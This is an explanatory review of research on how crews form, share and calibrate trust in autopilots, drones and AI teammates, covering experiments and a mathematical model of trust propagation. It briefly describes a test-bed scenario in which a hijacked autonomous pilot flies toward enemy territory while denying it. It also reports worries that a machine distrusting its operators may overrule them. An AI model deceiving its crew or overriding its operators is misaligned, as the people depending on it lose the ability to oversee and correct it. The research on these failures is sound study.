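# Trust in Automation Among Crews: How Teams Form, Share and Correct Their Reliance on Autonomous Systems

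## What trust in automation means for a crew

Trust in automation is a person's attitude about how far a machine that does part of their work will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose something by depending on it. Researchers have studied this attitude since the 1970s, usually with one person using one machine. But aircraft, ships and many military vehicles have crews of two or more people who have assigned roles, operate the vehicle together and share the outcome. Everyone in the crew uses the same autopilot or navigation system, and newer AI agents that plan and communicate are shared in the same way.

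Suppose a captain, a watch officer and a lookout on a ship's bridge all depend on one navigation system, which works out the ship's position and keeps it on course. The captain has sailed with the system for years and trusts it. The officer doubts the system but trusts the captain, and takes the captain's calm as a sign that somebody has checked the position. The lookout never sees the display and trusts the officer. If the system fails, no single answer describes whether the crew trusted it, and even asking each person would not explain why the officer kept quiet, because that depended on what the officer thought of the captain. In a real case cited in *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course and ran aground.

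### Trust is an attitude, reliance is behaviour

The definition of trust in the opening sentence comes from Lee and See, and most later work on trust in machines starts from it. The standard source for trust between people is *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions because you expect that party to do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control them. The definition covers only parties whom the truster sees as acting with a will of their own, so it fits a captain better than an autopilot.

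The definitions also place trust at different stages of a decision. Lee and See use a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. They treat trust as an attitude, while Mayer and colleagues treat it as an intention. Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024), in *Trust Us*, reconcile the two by proposing that people weigh their attitude against the risk they see in the situation, which determines whether they are willing to depend on the machine. Their example is a householder who says the home security system is good at detecting intruders but still asks a friend to stop by during a month away.

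Reliance comes last in the chain and is what people do, such as following the machine's advice, using it, or leaving its work unchecked. An operator may trust an autopilot and still fly by hand because there is no time to engage it or setting it up takes more effort than it saves. People may also rely on a machine they don't trust. Mayer and colleagues point out that an employee may cooperate with a colleague they don't trust because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal. By the same logic, an officer who thinks little of an autopilot may leave it engaged all night because the captain wants it on.

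People who trust a machine more do not necessarily depend on it more. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that had recorded both and found that the average correlation across people was quite low. In experiments that varied how reliable the machine was, better reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised use. Lee and See report an older result in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected more of its failures in one condition than people who scored low (53.4% against 18.7%).

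Self-confidence accounts for part of the gap. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, ran experiments in which people managed a simulated warehouse or looked for hostile ships, and could choose whether to use an automated aid. Their use of the aid correlated with the difference between their trust in it and their confidence in themselves. Crews often include both veterans and newcomers, who could therefore use a machine quite differently even if they trust it equally.

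### Calibration

Trust is calibrated when it matches how well the machine performs in a given situation. Over-trust means expecting more than the machine can do, and under-trust, which Lee and See call distrust, means expecting less. Over-reliance and under-reliance describe behaviour. Over-reliance is accepting the machine when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Over-reliance includes both missing an event that the machine failed to report and following an instruction that other information contradicts. The attitude and the behaviour need separate names because someone can over-trust a system for years without over-relying on it, as long as the system keeps being right.

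Lee and See add two more properties of trust, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how strongly trust responds to differences in capability. It is poor if a large improvement in the machine barely changes a person's trust. Specificity is whether a person trusts the right part of the machine at the right moment. A watch officer's trust has low functional specificity if it applies to "the autopilot" as a whole rather than to each of its modes. It has low temporal specificity if it stays the same in open water and in a narrow channel, where the system performs much worse.

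Good calibration doesn't guarantee good results, as the US National Academies' *Trusting AI Teammates* (2022) points out in a chapter written largely with military operations in mind. If the person and the machine tend to fail on the same cases, knowing when the machine will fail doesn't help, because the person would fail too. It can also make sense to rely on a machine that does a task worse than a person would, if that frees the person's attention for something more important, as is common on a crewed vehicle.

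### Counting the relations in a crew

A single operator with a single machine holds one trust relation. In a crew of n people sharing m machines, each person can trust or distrust each of the n − 1 others and each of the m machines. The people therefore hold

n(n − 1) + nm

relations between them. Give the bridge a separate autopilot alongside the navigation system, and three people and two machines yield 3 × 2 + 3 × 2 = 12. Half of those relations are between people. Adding a third machine would bring the total to 15, while adding a fourth person would bring it to 20.

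Each relation runs one way, so the captain may trust the officer without being trusted in return. Trust in a colleague also works differently from trust in a machine. A colleague, unlike an ordinary machine, knows that you are judging them and may act to earn your trust. Lee and See describe an experiment by Lewandowsky and colleagues in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand control of a pump to either an automatic controller or someone they believed was another operator. The same automatic controller ran the pump in both cases. Trust predicted handing over to the machine more strongly than handing over to the supposed human. People also delegated more to the supposed human when they thought that they themselves seemed untrustworthy. Lewandowsky and colleagues suggest that operators feel solely responsible when their partner is a machine and jointly responsible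 when it is a person. If so, a crew member faces both kinds of responsibility at once.

Twelve is a low estimate because it treats each machine as one object, although a person may trust one mode and not another. It also leaves out people who are not on board. In *Multidisciplinary perspectives on human‑AI team trust*, Tielman, Bailey and colleagues (2026) list among the field's open problems whether anyone can separate trust in an AI system from trust in the company that built it or the manager who brought it in.

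### Whether a machine can be a teammate

The count also includes only the trust that people hold. In *Shaping a multidisciplinary understanding of team trust in human-AI teams*, Ulfert, Georganta and colleagues (2024) propose a framework in which every team member, human or AI, judges every other, so the three people and two machines would have 5 × 4 = 20 trust relations. A machine's "trust" here is a stored estimate of how able and willing a colleague is. The machine updates this estimate from what it observes and uses it to decide, for instance, whom to ask for help.

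Tielman and colleagues report that some researchers object to applying the word "trust" to machines, because they think only humans can trust, and would rather developers spoke of expectation or reliability. They also report practical worries that machines will class people as untrustworthy, and that a machine which distrusts its operators may overrule them when it should not. Their answer is to call the machine's version "artificial trust", to show that it is inspired by human trust but may be quite unlike it. This seems a reasonable way to keep the mathematics without deciding whether machines can really trust.

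Behind this lies a broader quarrel over whether a machine belongs to the team at all. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, argue that some machines can. They compare two things a military pilot might depend on. The pilot treats an autopilot as part of the controls, setting heading and altitude much as one selects a floor in a lift. The same pilot would probably recoil from a dangerous mission on which an autonomous drone replaced a trusted wingman. Both machines hold the pilot's life in their hands, but with the drone the pilot has to wonder whether it will help when needed and whether it understands the threat in the same way. For Lyons and colleagues, a human-autonomy team needs five things:

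- the machine has enough authority and ability to act on its own;
- it communicates;
- what it communicates lets people understand its intentions;
- people and machine share mental models, that is, similar knowledge of the task, the equipment and one another's roles;
- each depends on the other to get the work done.

By this test an ordinary autopilot is a tool. The evidence that people see any machine as more than that is mixed. In one study that Lyons and colleagues describe, researchers asked workers about technologies they considered intelligent, and about a third called theirs a teammate. Those answers show how people talk about their machines rather than how the machines behave. A simulated drone operation tested behaviour more directly by giving one of three crew roles (pilot, navigator or sensor operator) to a software agent. Teams with the agent performed as well as all-human teams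 of novices and worse than a team with an expert in it. They also volunteered less information to one another, and anticipating a colleague's needs in that way is much of what people mean by being a good teammate.

Lee and See make the main objection, which is that loyalty and goodwill are central to trust between people, but automation has no intentions of its own. It reflects its designers' purposes, so a person who credits a machine with goodwill is either crediting the designers or making a mistake. Lyons and colleagues accept this for automation but expect people to start attributing intentions in earnest to more autonomous machines. The National Academies committee raises a different problem, which is that the idea of a team assumes a shared goal, and there may not be one in fast-changing operations. An AI system with broader information than its human colleagues may pursue what looks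 to them like the wrong objective, and they may distrust it even though it performs well.

Calling a machine a tool or a colleague does not change the number of relations within the crew, which remains twelve, but it does change what the six relations towards machines are about. People who see a machine as a tool ask whether it works, while those who see it as a colleague also ask what it is trying to do, and may forgive or suspect it for that reason.

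### Individuals, pairs and the team

Trust in a crew involves more than a list of one-way relations. Ulfert and colleagues separate trust by its object, which may be an individual member, a pair of members or the whole team. They also distinguish beliefs about how trustworthy the object is from beliefs about the state of the trust relationship. For example, the lookout may think that the captain and the officer are a competent pair but don't much trust each other. Five members make ten pairs, and each member may hold a view on all ten, including pairs they don't belong to. Ulfert and colleagues propose that these outside views contribute to trust in the whole team.

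At the top level, team trust is described as an emergent state, meaning that it grows out of the members' dealings with one another, takes time to form and keeps changing. Choosing trusting people does not produce it. Suppose two new crews start with identical individual attitudes. In one, the officer mentions that the navigation system was wrong twice last week, and the captain listens. In the other, the captain brushes off the same remark. After a month, the crews will probably differ in ways that nobody could have predicted from their initial attitudes.

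"Team trust" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Ulfert and colleagues use it to mean trust in the team, with the AI as one of its members. It can also mean the trust that a crew as a whole has in a machine, which includes how far the members agree. Ulfert and colleagues' framework allows for such disagreement, and they mention a doctor who refuses to rely on an AI system that a nurse on the same team is willing to use.

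These propositions still need testing. When Ulfert and colleagues searched for research on mutual or team trust in human-AI teams, they found 186 articles and kept four, two of them experiments. In both experiments, the researchers measured one human's trust, either in another member or in the team. The National Academies committee warned that studies of pairs cannot show how trust spreads through larger groups, and called for work on teams of three to eight and on networks of teams. Tielman and colleagues still report a shortage of studies with more than two team members.

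### Why an average can mislead

Researchers usually measure a team's trust by surveying each member and averaging the answers. Ulfert and colleagues report the criticism that this misses both the levels of trust and its changes over time, though they concede that there is no agreed alternative. Averaging is harmless when members roughly agree, but the result can be badly wrong when they don't.

A crew's average trust can match a system's reliability even when no member's trust is calibrated. Suppose a system's recommendations are right 80% of the time, and a person's trust is the share of recommendations they expect to be right. If three crew members have trust of 1.0, 1.0 and 0.4, their mean trust is 0.8, which equals the system's reliability. But two members overestimate that reliability by 0.2 and the third underestimates it by 0.4, so their errors cancel in the mean.

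The effects of these different levels of trust do not cancel out. Of every 100 recommendations, 20 are wrong. The two trusting members see no reason to check any recommendation, so if either is in charge, the crew accepts all 20 errors. The doubter expects most recommendations to be wrong and, with nothing else to go on, would reject all 100, including the 80 good ones. If every member's trust were 0.8, the crew would have the same mean, but its members would generally follow the system and have reason to check it, since they would expect one error in five. In the mixed crew, only the doubter has a motive to look for the 20 errors, and this helps only if the others listen.

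Treating trust as expected reliability is a simplification. Mayer and colleagues argue that trust requires more than predictability. A boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, but employees won't trust that boss with bad news. Tielman and colleagues doubt whether one can meaningfully compare a machine's trustworthiness score with questionnaire answers. The doubter's 0.4 might also reflect something other than a low estimate of reliability. The National Academies committee says distrust may be a separate state from weak trust, and a member who suspects that someone has hacked the system differs from the other two in more than confidence.

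The 80% figure is an average. Suppose the system is right 95% of the time in open water and 65% of the time near harbour, and the ship spends half its time in each. Three people who all hold their trust at 0.8 agree with one another and match the overall record, but they trust the system too little in open water and too much near harbour.

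## How trust in an autonomous system forms when people work with it together

People have some trust in a machine before they have seen it work. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) divides trust in automation into three types. Dispositional trust comes from a person's culture and personality, situational trust from the context, and learned trust from experience with the particular system. The paper cites a finding that Mexican citizens were more likely than US citizens to trust automated decision aids. Members of a crew may therefore disagree about how much to trust a new autopilot before any of them has experience with it.

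Early trust has to rest on what people can see or read. "Swift trust" is researchers' term for the trust that members of a new team extend to one another before they have any shared history. The review *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025) reports that when a robot joins a team, its appearance and functionality play a large part in such trust, but that work on the subject has seldom gone beyond theory.

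People also judge several things about a newcomer, and some take longer to judge than others. Mayer and colleagues split trustworthiness into ability, integrity (roughly, honesty and consistency) and benevolence, which is concern for the other party's good. Team researchers make a related distinction between cognitive trust, which is confidence in a colleague's competence and reliability, and affective trust, which is faith in the colleague's intentions and grows out of emotional ties. A written record can establish ability, but benevolence is harder to judge because people usually need some dealings with a colleague before they can tell whether the colleague cares about them.

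### Meeting an AI colleague on paper

Georganta and Ulfert (2024), in *My colleague is an AI! Trust differences between AI and human teammates*, tested first impressions with 127 people, most of them students. Participants did not work with anyone, but each imagined being the marketing expert in a five-person team organising an author's book tour. They read profiles of their colleagues and learned that the project was going well, but that the data analyst had to leave. The replacement was a "data analyst AI agent" for 59 participants and a "data analyst" for the other 68. The two profiles were otherwise the same.

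Participants rated the AI as less trustworthy than the human (3.75 against 4.02 on a five-point scale) and gave it less affective trust (3.58 against 4.02). Cognitive trust was almost identical, at 4.24 for the AI and 4.28 for the human. In their ratings, then, people accepted that the AI was competent but trusted its intentions less than the human's.

The experiment's measure of "trust behaviours" did not differ between the AI and the human either. Participants chose how the team should act in two situations, such as sharing out the work. Leaving the decision to a supervisor counted as low trust, and deciding together counted as high trust. The result is very weak evidence about reliance, because the average score was 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 4, which left the AI hardly any room to score lower than the human, and because the scores had almost no correlation with any of the trust ratings.

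### Working with one for an hour

Georganta and Ulfert then ran experiments with real joint work. In *Would you trust an AI team member?* (2024), 247 pairs of participants planned a fitness app by text chat, first for one group of customers and then for another. One person in each pair was the designer and the other the software developer. Each held six facts that their partner lacked, so they had to pool what they knew to choose the right features.

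In about half of the pairs, the software developer was presented as an AI but was actually another participant. Researchers use this method, called a Wizard of Oz design, to study machines that do not exist yet or that might break down during a study. The software developers in both conditions practised the same rules for writing like a chatbot, including sticking to facts and avoiding emotion, so the main difference between the conditions was what people believed about their partner.

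Designers who thought their partner was an AI rated it less trustworthy after the first round of work than those who thought their partner was human, and people who gave lower ratings also reported less trust after the second round. Designers with a supposed AI partner had less cognitive trust in it and identified less with their team, but affective trust did not differ significantly and the pairs performed equally well. This reverses the pattern from the imagined team, where people had less affective trust in the AI but no less cognitive trust. After an hour of chat, people seem to have found reasons to doubt their partner's competence simply because they thought it was a machine. Georganta and Ulfert suggest that people may expect more of an AI than of a person and rate it lower when it turns out to be ordinary.

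The software developers who played the AI also trusted their designer partners less than the other developers did (3.57 against 3.85). They knew their partners were human, so doubts about technology cannot explain the difference. Playing a machine may have made them feel like outsiders, or the designers may have written more coldly to a supposed AI and received colder replies. Either way, some of the trust gap came from how the two people treated each other.

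Georganta and Ulfert also ran the task with 106 three-person teams, adding a marketing expert. The software developer was again either a supposed AI or a human colleague, but this time the other two members' ratings showed no significant difference in trust towards the developer or in team trust. The table gives the average ratings from all three experiments, with the AI condition first and the all-human condition second. Trust was rated from 1 to 5 and identification with the team from 0 to 7. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

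| Measure | Imagined team (127 people) | Two-person teams (247) | Three-person teams (106) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive trust in the colleague | 4.24 / 4.28 | 3.95 / 4.25* | 3.93 / 3.95 |
| Affective trust in the colleague | 3.58 / 4.02* | 3.40 / 3.51 | 3.21 / 3.44 |
| Identification with the team | not measured | 4.66 / 5.23* | 5.30 / 5.28 |

The gap in cognitive trust vanishes in the larger teams, falling from 0.30 to 0.02, and so does the gap in identification. The gap in affective trust is 0.23, twice as large as in the pairs, but it is not statistically significant (p = 0.097) in a study with fewer than half as many teams. So the safer reading is that a second human removed the doubts about competence, and that the effect on affective trust is still unclear. Georganta and Ulfert also ran the two team sizes as separate experiments, partly with students from a different university,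 so they did not test the effect of team size directly.

They attribute the difference to belonging. A person who is alone with an AI has to think of "us" as one human and one machine, which may clash with how they see themselves. With another human present, the group feels more like an ordinary team. The review *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025) likewise reports that people trust agents less when they have no human teammates. If this explanation is right, experiments with a single operator will tend to underestimate how readily a crew accepts an AI member, and a crew's acceptance can rise without any improvement in the machine.

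### A test bed for crews whose machines fail

The supposed AI in the fitness-app experiments had no planned breakdowns. To study how failures affect trust, researchers at Arizona State University and their colleagues used a simulator modelled on the ground control station of the US Air Force's Predator drone. Three people, or two people and a machine, fly a remotely piloted aircraft and photograph targets on the ground. The navigator plans the route and sends the pilot the altitude and speed limits for each waypoint. The pilot flies the aircraft and negotiates altitude and airspeed with the photographer, or payload operator, who sets the camera, takes the picture and tells the others whether it is good. They communicate only by text. The simulator is well suited to studying trust because no one can photograph a target alone and every member's result depends on messages from the others.

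The drone experiment mentioned earlier, in which crews with a software agent did as well as novices, used this test bed with the agent as pilot. McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2018), in *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate*, also found that the ten teams with the agent processed individual targets less efficiently than the ten novice teams. In later work a confederate, a trained member of the research team, played the autonomous pilot from a script with a restricted vocabulary like the software's. This let the researchers decide when and how the pilot would go wrong.

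The main trust data come from 22 teams, each with two participants and the confederate. They flew ten missions of up to 40 minutes in two long sessions, one or two weeks apart, with 11 or 12 targets per mission. From the second mission onwards, every mission contained one automation failure and one autonomy failure:

- In an automation failure, a display went wrong, for example by showing faulty information about the next waypoint. The team could recover if all three members exchanged the information that the display should have given them.
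- In an autonomy failure, the pilot itself misbehaved by misunderstanding a message or failing to anticipate what the team needed. The two humans had to keep sending it the correct information until it complied.

The last ten minutes of the tenth mission also included a simulated cyber-attack. The hijacked pilot flew towards enemy territory while denying it, and the humans had to notice and report this. In *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2019), teams recovered from 65% of automation failures, such as a broken display, 64% of autonomy failures, in which the pilot misbehaved, and 41% of the attacks. But *An Empirical Exploration of Resilience in Human-Autonomy Teams*, which scored teams on how long they took to work out a new way of coordinating and put it into practice, found them more resilient to automation failures than to autonomy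 failures.

### What failures did to trust

The navigators and photographers answered 25 questions about trust after the fourth mission and again after the tenth. Average trust in the pilot fell from 4.09 to 3.54 on a five-point scale, and it fell in teams at every level of performance. McNeese and colleagues call the fall significant, although the overall effect of session in their table has a p-value of 0.051, just above the usual threshold. They also describe the direction of the answer scale in two opposite ways, which makes the raw scores harder to interpret. Demir, McNeese and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration of Teammate Trust and Interaction Dynamics in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, analysed answers from what appear to be the same 22 teams, since the participants' numbers, ages and sexes match. They grouped the questions statistically and found a clearer fall in trust in the pilot (p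 = 0.033), but no change in the participants' general willingness to be vulnerable to their teammates.

Demir and colleagues see the fall in trust as healthy calibration, because a pilot that keeps failing deserves less trust. The design makes this hard to confirm. With one autonomy failure per mission, the pilot behaved normally on more than 90% of targets, and the failure rate was constant from the second mission on. If participants' trust had tracked that rate, it would have leveled off. Trust may have kept falling because participants were still learning the rate, because repeated failures affected them more than successes did, or because they were reacting to the hijacking, which took place just before the second questionnaire. The first questionnaire came after three missions with failures, so the study has no measure of trust from before the pilot's first failure.

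Trust and performance are less closely linked than the main result suggests. McNeese and colleagues sorted the teams into low, medium and high performers, leaving out two that scored well on missions but overcame few failures. They conclude that low performers trusted the pilot less than the other two groups did. The clearest evidence comes from one question, which asked whether participants would tell the pilot about their own mistakes even if they couldn't monitor what it did. Medium performers scored highest at 4.35, followed by high performers at 3.79 and low performers at 3.31. Only the difference between medium and low performers was significant.

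The differences in the two humans' trust in each other were more consistent. When asked whether they wished they had a good way to keep an eye on their human teammate, low performers averaged 4.00, medium performers 3.40 and high performers 2.50. Poor results may have lowered trust in every teammate, or the low-performing teams may have done badly because the navigator and photographer were busy worrying about each other. McNeese and colleagues do not settle which caused which. *Trust and Team Performance in Human–Autonomy Teaming* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2021), a journal version of the work, likewise reports an association. The two humans exchanged messages for hours, so either one's view of the pilot may partly reflect the other's opinion.

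Trust helps a team recover from some failures more than others. In Demir and colleagues' analysis, trust in the pilot accounted for 12% of the variation in recovery from autonomy failures, and teams with moderate trust tended to recover better. Trust in the pilot did not predict recovery from automation failures. This makes sense because the pilot is still a useful source of information in an automation failure, such as a failed display. When the pilot itself fails, somebody has to suspect that it is wrong and also believe that it will respond to correction, and people with very high or very low trust lack one of those beliefs.

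Demir and colleagues found the same tension in the message logs. They recorded, minute by minute, whether each member had sent a message, and measured how strongly the three members' messaging patterns were coupled. Teams with stronger coupling trusted the pilot more but recovered from fewer autonomy failures. Regular exchange with the pilot seems to build trust but not to help when the pilot's contributions are wrong. The correlations are modest, and the analysis treats every answer as independent even though teammates shared missions and each person answered twice.

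Trust and results diverged even more in the computer simulation reported in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026). The scenario with an unreliable robot ended with the highest trust and the worst performance, while a scenario in which trust had to recover had the lowest trust and the highest productivity. No human crews took part, so the result shows what can follow from the model's assumptions about trust. Still, it is a reason not to treat a crew's rising trust as evidence that the system works.

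The kind of failure matters as well as the number. In an experiment that Purdue University described in 2026, Chung and Yang studied people who led mixed teams of humans and AI agents. Some agents had high ability and high integrity, some were honest but less able, and some were able but low in integrity. The leaders' trust fell for both kinds of flawed agent, and it was more sensitive to integrity than to ability. Their trust in human members stayed stable. In interviews and comments, they gave people a baseline of trust for being adaptable, and judged agents mainly on efficiency and obedience. If this result carries over to the drone test bed, the pilot's single denial of where it was flying in the last mission could have reduced trust in it more than several misread messages would, because the denial looks dishonest and misreading a message is a problem of ability.

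### When the crew runs several machines

A crew that works with several machines has to decide whether a failure in one is a reason to trust the others less. Researchers call it system-wide trust when people treat the machines as parts of one system, so that a failure in one lowers trust in all of them. They call it component-specific trust when people judge each machine on its own record.

The difference is easiest to see as a sliding scale. Let rᵢ be how often machine i is right and R the average for all the machines. As an illustration, a person's trust in machine i could be

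Tᵢ = (1 − w)rᵢ + wR

where w is the weight that the person gives to the group. Component-specific trust is w = 0, and complete system-wide trust is w = 1. Take four drones, three of which are right 95% of the time and one 55% of the time, for an average of 85%. A person with w = 0 trusts each drone correctly. With w = 1 the same person trusts all four at 0.85, which is 0.10 too little for each good drone and 0.30 too much for the bad one. Researchers call the loss of trust in the good machines the "pull-down effect". In this example the more dangerous error is the extra trust in the faulty machine, which borrows the reputation of its neighbours.

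Design can affect whether a fault changes people's trust in a whole system or only in the failing part. Lopez and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, had people use a simulated smart home in which one component became less and less reliable. Trust changed for every component when a single voice spoke for the whole house, but fell only for the failing component when four voices spoke for different parts of the house. The number of voices did not affect how people used the system, which is another case in which trust changed but reliance did not.

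Lyons, Mator and colleagues tested for the pull-down effect in 13 experienced US Air Force fighter pilots, some retired and some still flying, using a realistic cockpit simulator. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* (Dolan, 2024) reports that each pilot flew six scenarios with four uncrewed aircraft, watched them for errors, reported odd behaviour and picked one to strike a ground target. Four scenarios included an unreliable aircraft, and the other two had only reliable ones. If each of those four scenarios had just one unreliable aircraft, then of the 24 aircraft a pilot saw, 4 were unreliable, 12 were reliable but flew with an unreliable one, and 8 were in fully reliable groups. A pull-down effect would appear as lower trust in the 12 than in the 8.

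The researchers found no significant effect of this kind. The pilots lowered their trust in the faulty aircraft but not in the others. Watching an unreliable aircraft took more mental effort, and higher trust was associated with lower reported workload. The researchers had also given some of the aircraft different names and suggested that their capabilities differed. They expected this to help the pilots tell the aircraft apart, but it made no detectable difference. The pilots may not have needed the help, since their task already required them to check each aircraft and choose between them.

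Thirteen people are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and Lyons told Dolan that the result needs replication in other samples and fields. The study shows that system-wide trust is not inevitable, but it has no comparison group of novices, so it can't establish that expertise protected the pilots.

An average can also hide opposite biases among individuals. Chung and Yang (2026) studied how individuals rate one AI agent when another is present (announced by Purdue University in *New Paper on Individual Trust Bias Published in Human Factors*, 2026). Some participants showed assimilation, meaning their trust in one agent moved towards their trust in the other. Some showed contrast, so that a good agent looked better beside a bad one. Others showed no bias. Assimilation was more common than contrast. In the formula above, assimilation is a positive w and contrast is a negative w, so a group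 with equal amounts of both would have an average w near zero. The fighter pilots' result could in principle hide such a mixture.

These experiments measured what individuals think of several machines. In a crew, the value of w also affects how many separate opinions the members hold. Three people with two machines hold six opinions of the machines if they judge each one separately, but only three if each person trusts or distrusts "the system". Crewmates who differ in w can also see the same failure and disagree about the machines that still work. If one of four drones misbehaves, a crew member with a high w wants to ground all four, while a crewmate with w near zero wants to ground only the faulty one.

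## How one crew member's trust or distrust reaches the others

A lookout who never sees the navigation display still forms an opinion of the system, but has to get it from someone else. Researchers distinguish direct experience, which a person gains by working with a machine, from indirect experience, which comes from a teammate who has worked with it. The experiments on failing drone pilots and uncrewed aircraft mostly concerned direct experience. But the National Academies committee lists, among the consistent findings of two decades of research, that people's trust in automation both affects and is affected by others who might use it.

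Crew members gain indirect experience of an automated system through stated opinion, visible behaviour and reputation. If an officer says that the navigation system was wrong twice last week, the captain can ask what happened. Behaviour is harder to interpret, because an officer who does not check the ship's position may trust the system, may have checked it a minute ago, or may be doing what the captain wants. The system's reputation comes from people outside the crew, such as the ship's previous officers, usually without the evidence behind it.

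Visible behaviour matters most to people who don't operate the machine. In a report to the US Air Force, Montague, Lee and Xu distinguish between active users, roughly those who operate a technology, and passive users, who depend on someone else to operate it. They argue that the two groups can see the same technology differently, and that this can influence how individuals and teams form trust and how well they calibrate it.

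Most of the mathematics of reputation comes from online markets, where buyers must decide whether to pay a seller they have never dealt with. Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *Enabling Team of Teams*, describe centralised reputation systems, which store a single score for each seller, and decentralised ones, in which buyers keep private scores and share them with each other. A crew is closer to the decentralised kind, since nobody keeps an official score for the autopilot. Guo and colleagues think the market formulas do not transfer directly, because people's trust in robots has its own patterns, such as changing more after bad experiences than good ones and becoming steadier over time.

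### The Trust Inference and Propagation model

Guo and colleagues therefore built their own model, which they believe is the first mathematical framework for trust in teams with several people and several robots. For each person's view of each robot, the model keeps two running totals, α for good experience and β for bad. The person's expected trust is

α / (α + β)

so six units of good experience and four of bad give an expected trust of 0.60. The trust that the person reports on a given day varies around this value, following a Beta distribution with parameters α and β. The distribution narrows as the totals grow. Someone with α = 60 and β = 40 also has an expected trust of 0.60, but their reports vary much less.

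When the person works with the robot, both totals grow according to its results:

new α = α + s × p

new β = β + f × (1 − p)

Here p is the share of the work that the robot got right, s is how much this person gains from a success, and f is how much they gain from a failure. ("Gain" only means that a total goes up. A large f makes trust fall quickly when the robot fails.)

When a teammate works with the robot instead and reports their trust in it, the listener compares that report with their own trust. Let t be the listener's latest trust in the robot, u the trust that the teammate reports, and c the listener's trust in the teammate. If the teammate trusts the robot more than the listener does, the listener's good experience grows:

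new α = α + ŝ × c × (u − t)

If the teammate trusts it less, the listener's bad experience grows:

new β = β + f̂ × c × (t − u)

The gains ŝ and f̂ measure how strongly the listener responds to second-hand good and bad news.

Suppose a captain has α = 6 and β = 4, which gives a trust of 0.60, and the watch officer reports a trust of 0.3. The captain trusts the officer at 0.8 and has a gain f̂ of 5. The captain's β rises by 5 × 0.8 × (0.60 − 0.30) = 1.2, to 5.2, and trust falls to 6 / 11.2, or about 0.54, which is about a fifth of the way towards the officer's opinion. With half as much trust in the officer, the captain would end at 0.57. A captain with ten times the experience (α = 60, β = 40) would move only from 0.60 to 0.59, so the same remark affects newcomers much more than veterans.

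Good news changes this captain's trust less than bad news does, even if ŝ and f̂ are equal. A report of 0.9 is as far above 0.60 as a report of 0.3 is below it. The report of 0.9 adds 1.2 to α and raises trust to 7.2 / 11.2, or about 0.64. Trust therefore rises by 0.04 after the good report and falls by 0.06 after the bad one. The captain has had less bad experience than good, so adding the same amount to the bad total changes the ratio more. Whenever trust is above one half, a bad report will lower it more than an equally strong good report will raise it, even if people take both equally seriously.

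The formulas have some odd consequences. If the officer reports exactly 0.60, nothing changes, even though two people who reach the same view independently have reason to be surer of it than one. A repeated report also counts as new evidence. If the officer reports 0.3 again the next day without having used the system, the captain's trust falls further, to 0.49.

Guo and colleagues also proved what happens in the long run if two people take turns with a robot of constant reliability r, report their trust after every interaction, and never change their trust in each other. Each person's trust settles at a fixed value. If one of them does all the work with the robot and the other only listens, the worker's trust settles at

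s r / (s r + f (1 − r))

and the listener's trust ends up the same. For a robot that is right 90% of the time, this comes to 0.90 if the worker weighs successes and failures equally, but 0.75 if each failure counts three times as much as a success. A lookout who learned everything from such an officer would also end at 0.75. They would agree perfectly, and both would trust the robot too little.

When both people work with the robot, they may never agree completely. Suppose the captain weighs successes and failures equally, while the officer gives failures three times the weight of successes. On their own, their trust in the robot would settle at 0.90 and 0.75. If they instead take turns with the robot, trust each other at 0.8, and have gains of 1 from successes and from each other's reports, the captain's trust in the model settles at about 0.84 and the officer's at about 0.76. Talking roughly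 halves the gap, but it also moves the captain away from the correct value.

### Fifteen pairs and two drones

Guo and colleagues tested the model with 30 people in 15 pairs. In each of 15 sessions, both partners searched ten simulated locations for threats, with three seconds for each, while a drone highlighted possible threats. One drone was right 90% of the time and the other 60%. In every session, the computer randomly assigned one drone to each partner.

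After a session, participants saw how many correct choices they and their drone had made, and rated their trust in that drone from 0 to 1. The computer then showed each participant their partner's rating of the partner's drone, and the participant rated that drone too. Finally, each participant rated how much they trusted their partner's judgment of drones. The partners did not talk to each other, and neither saw the score of the other's drone.

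Average trust in the better drone rose from 0.57 to 0.83, while average trust in the worse one fell from 0.61 to 0.46. The gap between partners' ratings started at 0.27 for both drones and shrank to 0.06 for the better drone and 0.07 for the worse. Ratings would have converged somewhat even if partners hadn't exchanged them, because everyone was learning about the same two levels of reliability. Guo and colleagues therefore compared each participant with members of other pairs, and found final gaps of 0.11 for the better drone and 0.22 for the worse. Partners' ratings were closer to each other than to those of strangers who had worked with equally reliable drones, which suggests that partners influenced each other.

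The procedure probably exaggerates how far the partners came to agree. In every session, one partner rated each drone just after seeing the other's rating on the screen, and was told to take that rating into account. A partner who copied the rating without believing it would produce the same small gap between ratings as one who had changed their mind. The experiment also had no comparison group of pairs who did not share their ratings.

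Guo and colleagues then fitted three versions of the model to each participant's ratings. The table shows the root-mean-square error, which measures the typical distance between the model's expected trust and the trust people reported.

| Experience included in the model | Error for the 90% drone | Error for the 60% drone |
|---|---|---|
| Direct and indirect | 0.057 | 0.082 |
| Direct only | 0.085 | 0.107 |
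| Indirect only | 0.128 | 0.130 |

Including the partner's reports reduced the error by about a third for the better drone and a quarter for the worse. Direct experience alone fitted better than indirect experience alone, so people seem to have relied mainly on what they saw for themselves. The full model would have fitted somewhat better than the direct-only version in any case, because it has six adjustable numbers for each person and drone instead of four, and it had only 16 ratings to fit. In a harder test, with the last seven ratings hidden, the full model predicted them with errors of 0.052 and 0.077, but Guo and colleagues don't report the direct-only version's errors on this test.

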